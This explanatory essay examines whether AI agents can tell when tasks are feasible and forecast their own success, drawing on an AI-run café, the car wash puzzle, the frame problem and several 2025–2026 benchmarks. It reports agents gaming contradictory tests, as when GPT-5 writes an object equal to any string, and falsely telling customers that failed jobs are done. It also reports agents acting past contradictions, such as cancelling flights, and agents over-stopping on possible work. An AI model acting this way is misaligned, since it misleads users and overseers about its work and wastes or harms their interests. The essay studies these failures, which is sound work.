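# Can AI systems judge what is practical and feasible without constant human supervision?

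## What it means to know what is practical

A few years ago, developers mostly gave AI systems questions to answer. Now they give them whole jobs, such as managing a stockroom or running a study. Whether a person can leave a system alone with a job depends partly on whether the system can tell what can be done, with what resources and at what cost. A café in Stockholm provides a small example of the difficulty.

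Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI systems by giving them real businesses to run, put a system nicknamed Mona in charge of a café that opened in mid-April 2026. AP's *The barista is human* (2026) reports that human baristas make the coffee, while Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, handles nearly everything else, from hiring to stock.

Mona, an AI that Andon Labs set up to run a cafe in Stockholm, bought 120 eggs in its first week of ordering stock, although the kitchen has no stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook the eggs, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and the staff replied that the eggs would probably explode in it. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted Andon Labs' account with some disapproval in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*. A company's anecdote about its own experiment is not evidence of how often such mistakes happen, but this one shows several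 different ways of getting a practical matter wrong.

### How an agent works

Mona is a language model working as an agent. A language model is a system trained to predict text, and often images, that can then answer questions, write plans or choose actions. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It chooses an action, other software carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose its next action. The agent acts through tools, which are functions it can call, such as a web search, a payment or a robot's grasp.

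In each call, a model can take into account only what fits in its context window, a limited stretch of text. The model itself keeps no record from one call to the next, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) links this weakness to poor results on problems that require keeping track of a changing situation. For an agent to "remember" last week's orders, a program must store them and put them back into the window. Many models also have a reasoning mode, in which they write out intermediate steps before giving an answer or taking an action. This takes more time and money, but the model may catch what it would miss in a quick answer.

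### Where the egg order went wrong

To get the order right, Mona first needed the relevant facts. Any current language model has learned in training that eggs usually need cooking, but Mona could only learn that this kitchen lacks a stove from a person or an equipment list. That fact also had to be in its context window when it placed the order. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs told AP that Mona's trouble with orders probably comes from its limited context window, since the agent has no record of earlier orders once they drop out of it.

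The agent also has to apply the facts available to it without being prompted. Nobody asks a purchasing manager before each order whether the kitchen can cook the goods. Finally, once the staff objected, the agent had to revise its plan, which takes more than finding another appliance.

The eggs alone don't show whether Mona lacked the fact, had lost it, or had it and didn't use it. The oven is more informative. By then the staff had told Mona there was no stove, and warnings about whole eggs bursting in fast ovens are common enough in food writing that they were very likely in the model's training data. Mona fixed the part of the plan the staff had objected to and apparently didn't check the rest. One exchange is weak evidence, but if that reading is right, a longer memory would not have helped.

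### Feasible, practical, and six kinds of limit

A plan is feasible if someone can carry it out with the means, time, information and permissions available. It is practical if it is also worth its cost, time and risk compared with the alternatives. Buying a hot plate to boil the eggs would have been feasible, but whether it would have been practical depends on the price of the hot plate, what egg sandwiches sell for, and whether the café could have given the eggs away instead. A system might be good at spotting impossible plans and still be poor at this sort of comparison.

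A constraint is any condition that a plan must meet. Constraints come from six kinds of limit:

| Kind of limit | Example |
|---|---|
| Physical | A whole egg will probably burst in a high-speed oven. |
| Resources | A café with $5,000 in the bank cannot pay for a $20,000 refit. |
| Tools | An agent with an email account and no robot arm cannot pour coffee. |
| Information | An agent that has never seen the street cannot draw an accurate plan of the outdoor seating. |
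| Law and custom | A Swedish manager is not supposed to message staff outside working hours. |
| The system's own ability | An agent that loses sight of its past orders cannot keep a stock count from memory. |

General knowledge covers most physical limits, but an agent has to look up the balance of a particular café's account. The training text can contain little about what the model itself can and cannot do, because people wrote most of that text before the model existed.

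### Having knowledge and applying it

*Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) describes how, in early 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon asked four AI assistants whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four told him to walk, although he would need to have the car there to wash it.

The models very likely had the information that washing a car requires the car. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) reports an experiment on what overrides it. The experimenters measured the exact probabilities that seven open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download, gave to "walk" and "drive". With the car wash 100 metres away, six of the seven preferred walking under all six wordings of the question. Their average log-odds in favour of walking ranged from 2.2 to 13.8, or from roughly nine to one to a million to one. Larger models did not reliably do better.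 Across this and two similar scenarios, those six models answered 9 of 108 prompts correctly, while the seventh, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, answered 16 of 18 correctly.

Then the experimenters varied the distance. If a model had properly applied the hidden condition, the distance would have made no difference, because the car has to be at the car wash however close it is. Instead, the preference for walking fell with distance along the same S-shaped curve as for a trip to a coffee shop. The errand shifted the whole curve towards driving by a fairly constant amount, so the condition had some effect, but only as one consideration weighed against the distance, when it should have settled the answer. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), which shows Gemini and DeepSeek making the same mistake, calls this salience bias, meaning that the number in the question influences the answer more than a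 requirement the question leaves unstated.

The text around the question also affects whether a model answers it correctly. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with instructions to reason through a fixed structure before answering. With those instructions alone, the model gave the right answer, "drive", in all 100 trials. With the same instructions inside a production prompt, the standing directions that a commercial product gives its model, it was right in 6 of 20 trials under one version and in none of 20 under another. A working agent's context window is usually crowded, so a test with short, clean questions may overstate its ability.

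The car wash puzzle is limited evidence because it is something of a trick question. Asking "walk or drive?" implies that both are sensible, and a person who is half listening might also say "walk". The puzzle is also so well known now that newer models may get it right from memory. But the gap between what a model knows and what it does, which researchers call the knowing-doing gap, also appears in tasks without a trick. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) reports an experiment in which Gemma2 27B, a Google model, had to compute a standard rule for choosing among options with uncertain payoffs, one that gives a bonus to rarely tried options, and then choose by that rule. The model's working was correct 89% of the time, but its choices did not always follow it.

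*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, on physician-written medical cases, some of them hazardous. A simple classifier that read the model's internal activity could rank a hazardous case above a harmless one 98.2% of the time, while the model's written answers flagged only 45.1% of the hazards. The paper subtracts one number from the other and reports a gap of 53 points, but the two numbers measure different things, and a classifier can extract information that the model has no way of using. The finding is good evidence that the information was present in some form, and weaker evidence that the model was close to acting on it.

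The gap probably has several causes. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) finds that it is the main source of error for every strong system tested, including a reasoning model. The paper traces it sometimes to a failure to combine facts, sometimes to an irrelevant cue, and sometimes to a poor choice of the next sub-goal. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, one fast model read the state of the room almost perfectly, yet telling it the next sub-goal raised its score by 16 points. No amount of extra facts produced that gain. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in simple grid worlds in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, but they caution that their measurements separate having information from acting on it without identifying why a given action failed. For calculations, *Agentic Large Language Models* recommends having the model write a program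 and ordinary software run it, but there is no comparable workaround for deciding what a kitchen can use.

### An old problem

When the car wash question reached the forum Hacker News, commenters connected it with the frame problem, which the computer scientists McCarthy and Hayes (1969) described in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*. McCarthy and Hayes wanted a program that would decide what to do by proving, in formal logic, that a strategy would reach its goal. One of their examples was a person who looks up a telephone number and makes a call. To complete the proof, they had to add that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. With *n* possible actions and *m* properties of the world that can change, a programmer might have to write *m* × *n* statements of this sort, nearly all specifying that an action leaves a property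 unchanged. A hundred actions and a thousand properties would make 100,000 statements.

They also listed ways the call could fail. Someone may have torn out the page, the telephone system may be out of order, or the other person may suddenly be incapacitated. A programmer can write an exception for each of these and still think of more. In *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy (1977) called this the qualification problem, meaning that nobody can list in advance all the conditions an action needs to succeed. He suspected that the frame problem was a special case of it. His standard example was crossing a river by rowboat, which requires oars and a boat that doesn't leak. In *Circumscription* (1980), he added that the rowlocks must be unbroken and fit the oars.

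McCarthy's proposed solution was circumscription, a formal rule for jumping to conclusions. The reasoner assumes that the only obstacles are the ones that follow from the facts at hand, and concludes that the boat can be used unless one of them prevents it. If a leak is added to the facts, the conclusion no longer follows, whereas in ordinary logic new premises never invalidate an existing proof. McCarthy acknowledged that the result is a conjecture, correct only if the reasoner has taken all the relevant facts into account. A buyer who assumes that a café can use eggs unless something prevents it is reasoning the same way, and needs to know that the café has no stove.

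In *Cognitive Wheels*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1984) illustrates the difficulty with a story. A robot called R1 learns that its spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb, so it pulls the wagon out. The bomb is also on the wagon. R1 has that information but fails to infer that moving the wagon will move the bomb too. The designers then build R1D1, which works out the side effects of its actions before it acts. It has just finished proving that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and has started another proof, when the bomb goes off. Their next robot, R2D1, sorts implications into relevant and irrelevant ones, but the bomb goes off while it is still listing the ones to ignore.

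Dennett was interested in access to knowledge. Even a robot given every fact, with the right probability attached to each, must still find the one that matters before the bomb explodes. He used the term "installation problem" for the difficulty of getting everyday facts into a machine in a usable form, and he split it into the questions of what information the machine needs and what format or mechanism should hold it. Language models have made the first question much less pressing, because they absorb from text the common sense that programmers once tried to write out by hand. The car wash answers suggest that the second is still a problem, because the model holds the relevant fact but does not reliably retrieve it when a question calls for it.

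The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* treats the technical version of the problem as more or less solved for logic-based programs, and the wider question of relevance as still in dispute. It is not obvious whether the wider question applies to language models, because its classic form assumes a machine that stores sentences and draws inferences from them, and neural networks do not clearly work that way. Language models still make similar mistakes, though possibly for different reasons. *ProRAC* (2025), a study of how models reason about actions, found that they lost track of the state of objects, overlooked indirect effects and disregarded preconditions stated in the prompt. It matches these errors to the frame problem, the related ramification problem and the qualification problem.

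### What counts as understanding

Dennett pointed out that we credit a man making a midnight snack with some grasp of what he is doing because we believe he would have acted differently had the turkey been poisoned, or the knife too fragile to spread mayonnaise. We can test an AI manager the same way, by taking away the stove or halving the budget and checking whether the plan changes as it should, time after time. By this standard, understanding what is practical means behaving reliably under unfamiliar constraints. One right answer may be luck, and a system can meet a familiar constraint by repeating what somebody once wrote.

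Some philosophers ask for more than good behaviour. Hubert Dreyfus argued that a program needs a context to tell which facts are relevant, then a broader context to recognise that one, and so on without end. Wheeler (2008) takes up that argument in *Cognition in Context* and defines the frame problem as the difficulty of explaining how a system that works without magic can be sensitive to relevance that shifts with the situation. On this view, good behaviour itself needs explaining. Others hold that words mean nothing to a system that has never perceived or handled what they name. McCarthy and Hayes found a purely behavioural definition of intelligence vague and preferred to ask whether a machine has an adequate model of the world.

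Someone deciding whether to leave an agent in charge of a kitchen can mostly set aside the question of what it means to know what is practical, since what matters there is what the agent will do. But an explanation of its behavior is still useful, because without knowing why a system behaved well in the cases people tried, it is hard to tell how far that good behavior will extend to new ones.

### Four levels of supervision

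People are not especially good planners either. They get by, Dennett suggested, on remembered lore and frequent checks as they go along. Supervision adds checks from outside, and a person can supervise an agent at four levels:

- Every step: a person approves each action before it takes effect.
- Set checkpoints: the agent works freely between points that a person has fixed in advance, such as any order above a certain sum.
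- On request: the agent works alone and calls for a person when it judges that it needs one.
- Review afterwards: a person inspects the finished work and corrects it.

According to AP, Andon Labs told Mona to run the café profitably, work out the operational details itself, and ask for new tools if it needed them. Willison thinks such experiments need a human operator in the loop for outbound actions that affect other people, because the suppliers and police officials who had to deal with Mona's mistakes had never agreed to take part. A human would then have to approve every outgoing message or order. In the egg case, the correction came after the purchase, from baristas who knew what the oven would do.

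A person who approves every step can catch a limit that the agent has missed, but has to read everything. Supervision on request takes less work, but it doesn't protect against the limits the agent overlooks. An agent planning to cook eggs will ask whether there is a stove only if it has already noticed that it needs one. Reviewing the work afterwards takes little attention while the work is going on, and it suits mistakes that are easy to undo, such as buying too many eggs, but not mistakes like signing the wrong lease.

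## Does the model notice that a task cannot be done?

The simplest way to test whether an agent notices that it cannot do a task is to give it one for which it lacks a tool. If someone asks an agent to pay an electricity bill and none of its tools can make a payment, the agent should say so and stop.

An agent can make two kinds of error when judging whether a task is possible. The false continue rate is the share of impossible tasks it keeps working on, and the false stop rate is the share of possible tasks it declares impossible. Anyone deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised needs both rates, but the first is much easier to find.

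### How to make an impossible task

Measuring false continues requires tasks that really are impossible. Taking away a tool may not be enough, because the agent may find another way to do the job. For *ToolBeHonest*, a 2024 benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks), experts worked out by hand what made each task unsolvable. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models scored only 37–45% at recognising such tasks. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents FeasiGen, a method for constructing impossible tasks automatically.

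They start with tasks that come with a fixed list of tools, *T*, so that the agent cannot go and find a new one. Three agents, running on GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, attempt each task. For each successful run, FeasiGen records the set of tools the agent used: *S*₁, *S*₂ and *S*₃. It treats the tools that appear in every set as critical:

*C* = *S*₁ ∩ *S*₂ ∩ *S*₃

It then removes them, which leaves the list *T′* = *T* ∖ *C*, meaning everything in *T* that is not in *C*.

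Suppose three agents pay the bill. One uses a contact search, a bill lookup and a payment tool, another uses only the lookup and the payment tool, and the third uses those two and a calendar. FeasiGen removes the lookup and the payment tool because all three agents used them. The next agent can still try the contact search and the calendar, but it can't pay the bill with them.

This produced 1,036 impossible tasks from 2,327 existing ones. Of these, 445 came from BFCL, a test of how well models call software functions. Another 300 came from StableToolBench and 184 from API-Bank, both of which cover a wide range of online services. The last 107 came from τ-bench, where an agent serves simulated retail and airline customers over several turns of conversation.

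The instructions told every model to judge whether the task was feasible before attempting it. If a tool was missing, the model had to reply "STOP" and name what was missing. It was not allowed to fill the gap from its own knowledge.

### How often the agents carried on

The table shows nine models' rates and token use, averaged over the four datasets. Tokens are the word fragments that providers use to measure and bill for a model's work.

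| Model | False continue rate | Tokens when it stopped | Tokens when it carried on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.5% | 1,300 | 6,000 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.3% | 1,700 | 3,900 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 44.7% | 2,700 | 7,200 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 48.9% | 3,600 | 9,800 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.6% | 3,000 | 8,800 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55.4% | 3,800 | 10,300 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 57.8% | 2,400 | 8,700 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 61.1% | 2,500 | 8,600 |
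| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.9% | 1,800 | 8,900 |

Models that completed more tasks were not reliably better at stopping when a task was impossible. DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed more of the original, possible tasks than GPT-5.5 (59.6% against 51.1%), but carried on with impossible ones more than twice as often. Larger models were not reliably better at stopping either. The largest Qwen3.5 model did best in its family, but the 27B model beat two larger ones. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B did worse than the 70B version because it tended to offer partial answers and alternatives instead of stopping. Results varied most on the customer-service tasks, from 25.2% for GPT-OSS-120B to 99.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

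Carrying on used between two and five times as many tokens as stopping. To see what this does to a budget, let *c* be the cost of stopping early, *p* the false continue rate and *r* the ratio of the two costs. The average impossible task then costs

(1 − *p*) × *c* + *p* × *r* × *c* = *c* × (1 + *p*(*r* − 1)).

For GPT-5.5, *p* is 0.235 and *r* is about 4.5, so the average impossible task uses 1.8 times as many tokens as it would if the agent always stopped. For Qwen3.5-9B, *p* is 0.739 and *r* is 5.0, so the ratio is about four. These runs lasted ten turns at most. A longer job would waste more tokens, but they might matter less than what the agent had bought, deleted or promised along the way.

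### Problems with the test

An instruction to check the tools before starting helps the model notice that a task cannot be done. Agents in ordinary use often get no such instruction, so their false continue rates are probably higher than those in the table.

Two annotators checked a sample of 283 supposedly impossible tasks and found that an agent could still complete 15 of them (5.3%), eight by using another tool. For example, FeasiGen had removed a dictionary but left a wiki and a search engine. A model was right to carry on in such cases. These mislabelled tasks make little difference to the results, though. Even if GPT-5.5 had carried on with all of them, its rate on the others would still be about 19%.

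A model may also know the answer without the tool. Cheng and colleagues checked 100 continued tasks by hand and found that in 91 the agent had answered without calling any of the required tools. They suspect that the models had memorised answers from the public datasets. For some tasks, general knowledge could be enough, since a model trained on dictionaries can define a word without looking it up. The instructions forbade this, so it counts as an error, but a much less serious one than falsely claiming to have made a payment. It is hard to tell how many errors were harmless. The paper's count of impossible tasks "correctly completed" equals its count of false continues for every model on every dataset, which cannot be right if many of those runs failed, the assumption behind the paper's cost figures.

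### Planning before acting

Another set of trials divided the work between two models. A planner broke the task down and identified the abilities it required, and an executor then carried out the plan. The mean rate of false continues was 49.4% across the nine models working alone and 11.9% across the eight pairs. The paper's headline result is a drop in the average from 54.6% to 17.5%, but that compares DeepSeek-V4-Pro working alone with DeepSeek-V4-Pro carrying out GPT-5.5's plans. GPT-5.5 alone had a rate of 23.5%, so much of that improvement came from having a better model do the planning.

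Working alone, Qwen3.5-122B carried on with 57.8% of the impossible tasks. As a planner, it let through only 2.6% with one executor and 4.1% with another. The model could evidently compare what a job needed with a list of tools, as long as the set-up required it to do so before starting work. The car wash answers showed the same failure to act on available knowledge.

But the pairs were tested only on impossible tasks, so a planner that rejected everything would have had a perfect false continue rate of 0%. To calculate a combined score for the pairs, Cheng and colleagues used the executor's success rate from its solo runs, which assumes that the planner never rejects a task the executor could have done.

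### Giving up too easily

The paper gives no false stop rate for single agents either. Its combined score awards a point for stopping on an impossible task or completing a possible one, so it doesn't distinguish false stops from other failures. On τ-bench, an agent that answered "STOP" to everything would score 39.3%, because 107 of the 272 tasks are impossible. The best of the nine models, GPT-5.5, scored 37.1%. Averaged over the four datasets, always stopping would score about 37%, well behind GPT-5.5's 61.2%, so the strategy compares this well only where the possible tasks are hard.

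False stops may have been fairly common. FeasiGen kept only tasks that all three of its reference agents had solved, which yielded 107 from τ-bench and 184 from API-Bank. But in the evaluation, GPT-5.5 completed only about 32 of the original τ-bench tasks and 96 of the original API-Bank tasks. Stricter scoring or repeated attempts could explain the difference, or the instruction to judge feasibility first could have made the agents give up on work they could do.

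In ordinary use most tasks are possible, so false stops matter more. If five of 100 jobs are impossible, an agent with a false continue rate of 10% and a false stop rate of 20% will catch four or five of the impossible jobs and abandon 19 of the possible ones. Whoever answers its calls for help will find a real obstacle only about one time in five, and may well stop looking carefully. *WindowsWorld* (2026), a test of agents that operate desktop programs, reports that an agent from UiPath scored high on infeasible tasks despite doing poorly on the rest, because it often judged tasks incomplete whether they were possible or not. GPT-5.2, by comparison, succeeded on only 25% of the infeasible tasks.

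Liu and colleagues built 263 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in a pair differ by a single change, such as a missing tool or a contradictory instruction, so that the agent should act on one and refuse or ask a question on the other. A model gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so a model that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that guesses scores at most 25%. Of the 17 models tested, the best were Gemini 3.1 Pro with 59.5% and Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.4%.

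The two models behaved very differently despite those nearly equal scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 9.5% of the tasks where it should have acted and 34.6% of those where it should have stopped. For Opus 4.7, the figures were 23.5% and 21.0%. Some failures on the tasks where the models should have acted were botched attempts, so those rates are only upper limits on false stops. Still, someone choosing between the two would pick Opus if they mainly feared harm from needless action and Gemini if they mainly feared interruptions.

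Missing tools were the easiest of the eight kinds of obstacle, and these results can be used to check FeasiGen's. Among pairs in which the model had handled the possible version, GPT-5.5 failed to stop on 22% of the impossible versions, GPT-OSS-120B on 18% and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 43%. Cheng's figures for the same models were 24%, 24% and 55%. The two benchmarks were built in different ways, so their fairly close agreement makes it less likely that FeasiGen's results come from its wrong labels or memorised answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which FeasiGen did not evaluate, stopped every time on this measure, though there were only 30 to 39 pairs for each kind of obstacle.

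Contradictory instructions were much harder. On average, the models acted correctly on 90% of the consistent versions but stopped on only 41% of the contradictory ones. Seven models cancelled a customer's flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. When the obstacle came up only during the work, 74% of the failures happened after a tool had returned the information that should have stopped the agent. The models were no more careful when a task would change something than when it only required a report.

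The newest models in these tests are from before June 2026, and developers have released stronger ones since. It is hard to predict from past progress how those would do, because progress varied by model family. From one generation to the next, Claude and Gemini models became better at stopping, by 13 and 22 percentage points respectively, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek models became better at acting but worse at stopping.

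### Inventing a way through

An agent can read a list of tools, but on a website it has to notice that a button is missing, which is harder. In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran agents on websites, office software and programming tasks until the agents reached a point where something was wrong. The researchers saved everything the agent had seen up to then and asked various models for the next action. Another model, o4-mini, graded the answers.

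In some of these snapshots the task could not be done, for instance because the form lacked the field the user wanted filled in. The models often acted as if it could, sometimes by clicking a button that did not exist. They did this in 41% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) to 65% (Llama 3.3 70B) of cases, excluding two DeepSeek models with incomplete results. The other responses were not all good, because the grader had a middle category for agents that kept looking without inventing anything or reporting the problem. The grader agreed with human judges only 76% of the time, so small differences between models mean little. All the models are also old now.

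An invented step can do damage. In one case, an agent had to message two employees about their passwords. After messaging Mike Chen, it tried to open a conversation with Mark Johnson, but the click failed and the screen still showed the conversation with Mike. The agent assumed the click had worked and sent Mark's message to Mike.

Agents can also claim success when they have failed. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, looked at 1,730 failed customer-service runs by eight models and found that in 36% of them the agent told the customer that the job was done. For example, an airline agent might confirm a refund when the database had no record of it. These tasks were possible, but an agent that doesn't notice its own failure is unlikely to notice that a task is impossible. Agents made these false claims in 45% of failed airline runs and 47% of failed retail runs, but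 only 3% of failed telecoms runs, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. The telecoms tasks may differ in other ways too, so the checking may not fully explain the lower rate.

Other language models that read the transcript were not much help in telling false successes from real ones. The best scored 0.65, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. They tended to treat the agent's confident closing message as evidence that it had done the work.

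### Satisfying a contradictory test

A task can also be impossible because the test for success is wrong. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests used to check programs in coding tasks. For example, if a function should turn 2 into 4, they either changed the test to expect 5 or added a second test that contradicted the original. They told the agent not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if it found them flawed. The agent could pass only by violating the task description, so every pass was a kind of cheating.

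In a set of tasks based on real software repairs, GPT-5 passed 54% of those with contradictory tests and 76% of those with one changed value. On short programming puzzles with one changed value, it passed only 2.9%.

One test required the same value to equal two different strings. GPT-5 responded by writing a new type of object that counts as equal to any string. Programmers don't do that by accident, so it is hard to attribute the response to a failure to notice the contradiction. GPT-5 needed some representation of the contradiction to get around it, so its mistake was deciding to continue.

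That decision was quite easy to influence. In the main trials, the agents had to keep going for a fixed number of turns, so they had no way to follow the instruction to stop. When they were then allowed to submit a phrase that flagged the task for a person and ended the run, GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory repairs fell from 54% to 9%, and that of OpenAI's o3 fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Success on the unaltered tasks dropped only slightly, which suggests that the option did not often lead agents to stop unnecessarily.

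The wording of the instructions also affected how often the model cheated. On the short puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% of the time under the strict ones. The effect was smaller on the software repairs, where looser wording raised the rate from 54% to 66%. It is easy to give an agent explicit permission to stop and a way to do so, but how well this works depends on the model and the task.

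### Whether reasoning helps

The evidence on whether reasoning helps appears to conflict. Cheng and colleagues ran three Qwen3.5 models with reasoning on and off. Reasoning lowered the false continue rate from 75.7% to 61.1% for the 35B model and from 72.4% to 57.8% for the 122B model, but raised it from 40.0% to 44.7% for the 397B model. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that training models to reason made them worse at declining to answer.

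AbstentionBench has more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. Others are maths or science problems with the facts removed, leaving only the final question. The paper compares two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models declined such questions 24% less often on average, and they declined less often even in maths and science, the subjects in which they had the most training. They often made up the missing facts.

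Part of the explanation is that these experiments vary different things. Turning on a reasoning mode lets a trained model reason for longer before it answers. Reasoning training changes the model itself, largely by rewarding correct answers to problems that have one, so the model gets little practice at declining. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect this is the cause, and they have some evidence from Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. The models generally got better at declining through the earlier stages, then got worse after the stage that rewards verifiably correct answers.

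The tasks differ as well. In FeasiGen, the model has to compare a job with a written list of tools, and extra steps are useful for that. In the other benchmark, the model isn't asked whether the question has an answer, so it can use the extra steps to produce one. With a larger token budget, the reasoning model s1.1 answered more of the answerable questions correctly, but it declined the unanswerable ones no more often, and sometimes less often.

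A model can also recognise that a task cannot be done and answer anyway. The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their intermediate steps and then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise finds that reasoning models can tell internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to decline when it isn't. The largest Qwen3.5 model seems to have done something similar. It replied briefly that it had no suitable tool when run without reasoning, but with reasoning it tended to suggest outside services the user could try, which did not count as stopping.

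The most likely explanation is that reasoning helps a model find the obstacle, while the usual training for reasoning encourages the model to answer anyway. An instruction describing when to decline made both ordinary and reasoning models decline more often, so it can offset some of that pressure. But the evidence for this explanation is thin, because the comparison of training methods covers only two older models, and varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. A model can also use reasoning to defend a mistake. Of the eight models that Advani compared, Qwen3-Max-Thinking most often reported a failed job as done. It did so in 79% of its failures, arguing in its reasoning that the work was complete without checking whether it was.

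## Can the model predict its own success, time and cost?

Most jobs people give to agents are possible, but an agent can still fail at them, or finish them late and over budget. Before handing over a job, a person would like to know how likely the agent is to succeed, how long it will take and what it will cost. The easiest way to get a forecast is to ask the agent. When researchers have tried this, the forecasts of success have nearly always been too high, while those of running time are usually too long and those of computing cost usually too low.

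### Calibration and ranking

An agent's predictions of its own success are well calibrated if, for example, it completes about 70 of every 100 jobs it had given a 70% chance of success.

The Brier score measures how far a set of probabilities was from the outcomes. If the forecast is *c*, and *Y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the score for one job is (*c* − *Y*)², and the forecaster's score is the average over all jobs. Zero is perfect, and a forecaster that always answers 50% scores 0.25. If the true chance of success is *p*, the expected score is

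*p*(1 − *p*) + (*c* − *p*)².

No forecaster can reduce the *p*(1 − *p*) part, which comes from the uncertainty of the job itself. The rest is smallest when *c* equals *p*, so overstating or understating confidence makes the expected score worse. For this reason, Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, uses the score as a reward for training agents.

Ranking jobs by their chance of success is a separate ability from calibration. Suppose an agent gives 95% to five jobs that it completes and 85% to five that it fails. Its ranking is perfect, because every success got a higher number than every failure. But its average forecast is 90% and its success rate is 50%, and its Brier score of 0.36 is worse than the 0.25 it would get by answering 50% every time. Those constant forecasts would be perfectly calibrated on these jobs, but they wouldn't help anyone choose between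 them.

The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. It is 1 for the agent that answered 95% and 85%, and 0.5 for an agent that guesses at random.

Poor calibration is easier to fix than an inability to distinguish the jobs the agent will complete from those it will fail. With enough records of past jobs, a person can learn that this agent succeeds when it predicts a 95% chance of success and fails when it predicts 85%. The records can't be used this way if the agent gives the same numbers to both kinds of job.

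### Forecasts of success

Early results were encouraging. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that Anthropic's larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions in a suitable format. They also trained models to predict whether they knew an answer before proposing one. The models did this well, although they were less well calibrated on new kinds of task. But an agent's success depends on a long series of steps, and at the start the agent has not seen most of what it will run into.

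Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chance of success on each of 1,140 short Python tasks before attempting it. The prompt included a warning that a wrong prediction could lead to a very serious mistake. Every model still overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to solve them. The more capable models made better predictions only in the Claude family. The experimenters had to turn off hidden reasoning, because a model could otherwise have solved the task while making its prediction.

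*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested predictions on longer jobs, using 100 software changes from the benchmark SWE-bench Pro, which typically involve several files. One copy of a model did the work and another estimated the first copy's chance of success. Before the work, the second copy could read the code but not run it. During the work it saw the steps so far, and afterwards it reviewed the finished change. The table shows the average estimates from during and after the work.

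| Model | Actual success | A quarter of the way | Halfway | Three quarters | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

Before starting work, Gemini's estimates of its chance of success averaged 99%. For a model that succeeds 22% of the time, always estimating 99% would give a Brier score of 0.76, and always estimating 22% would give 0.17 (lower is better).

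Claude's averages during the work look much better, but they were little help in deciding which runs to stop. Its confidence fell about as fast on the jobs it completed as on the jobs it failed, and its AUROC at the halfway point was 0.52. The estimates rose again after the model saw the finished work. Across the three models, AUROC was 0.53 to 0.64 before the work and 0.51 to 0.58 afterwards, even though the models had more information by then. With only 100 tasks, those differences could be chance, but they were in the same direction for all three models. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible-looking solution distracts the reviewer from how hard the problem was. In one case, the model estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand and correctly named the main risk, then raised its estimate to 82% after seeing the code, which failed.

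Barkan and colleagues also collected estimates during longer work, but from the agent doing the work. Ten models attempted 499 repairs from SWE-bench Verified, an older set of real software problems, and gave an estimate after every tool call. All ten were overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more so as they worked. Kaddour's group saw the opposite with Claude Opus, perhaps because their prompt told a separate copy of the model to look for signs of confusion. Only four of the ten models ranked the tasks significantly better after finishing than after the first step, and the reasoning models did no better than the others.

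Kaddour's group got better estimates of success by telling the reviewer to look for bugs. The average gap between stated confidence and actual success fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude, at a little over twice the cost per review. For GPT, the instruction lowered all the estimates by about the same amount, and a simple statistical correction of the ordinary estimates reduced the gap much further, to 0.01. For Claude and Gemini, the instruction lowered the estimates more on failed work, so those reviewers may have found real bugs, though the effect was not statistically significant.

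The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) reports that small models tend to be overconfident on all kinds of task, and larger ones on difficult tasks. This is consistent with the contrast between the quiz questions and the software jobs. Developers have released stronger models since these tests, but those models may still be overconfident on longer jobs that are difficult for them.

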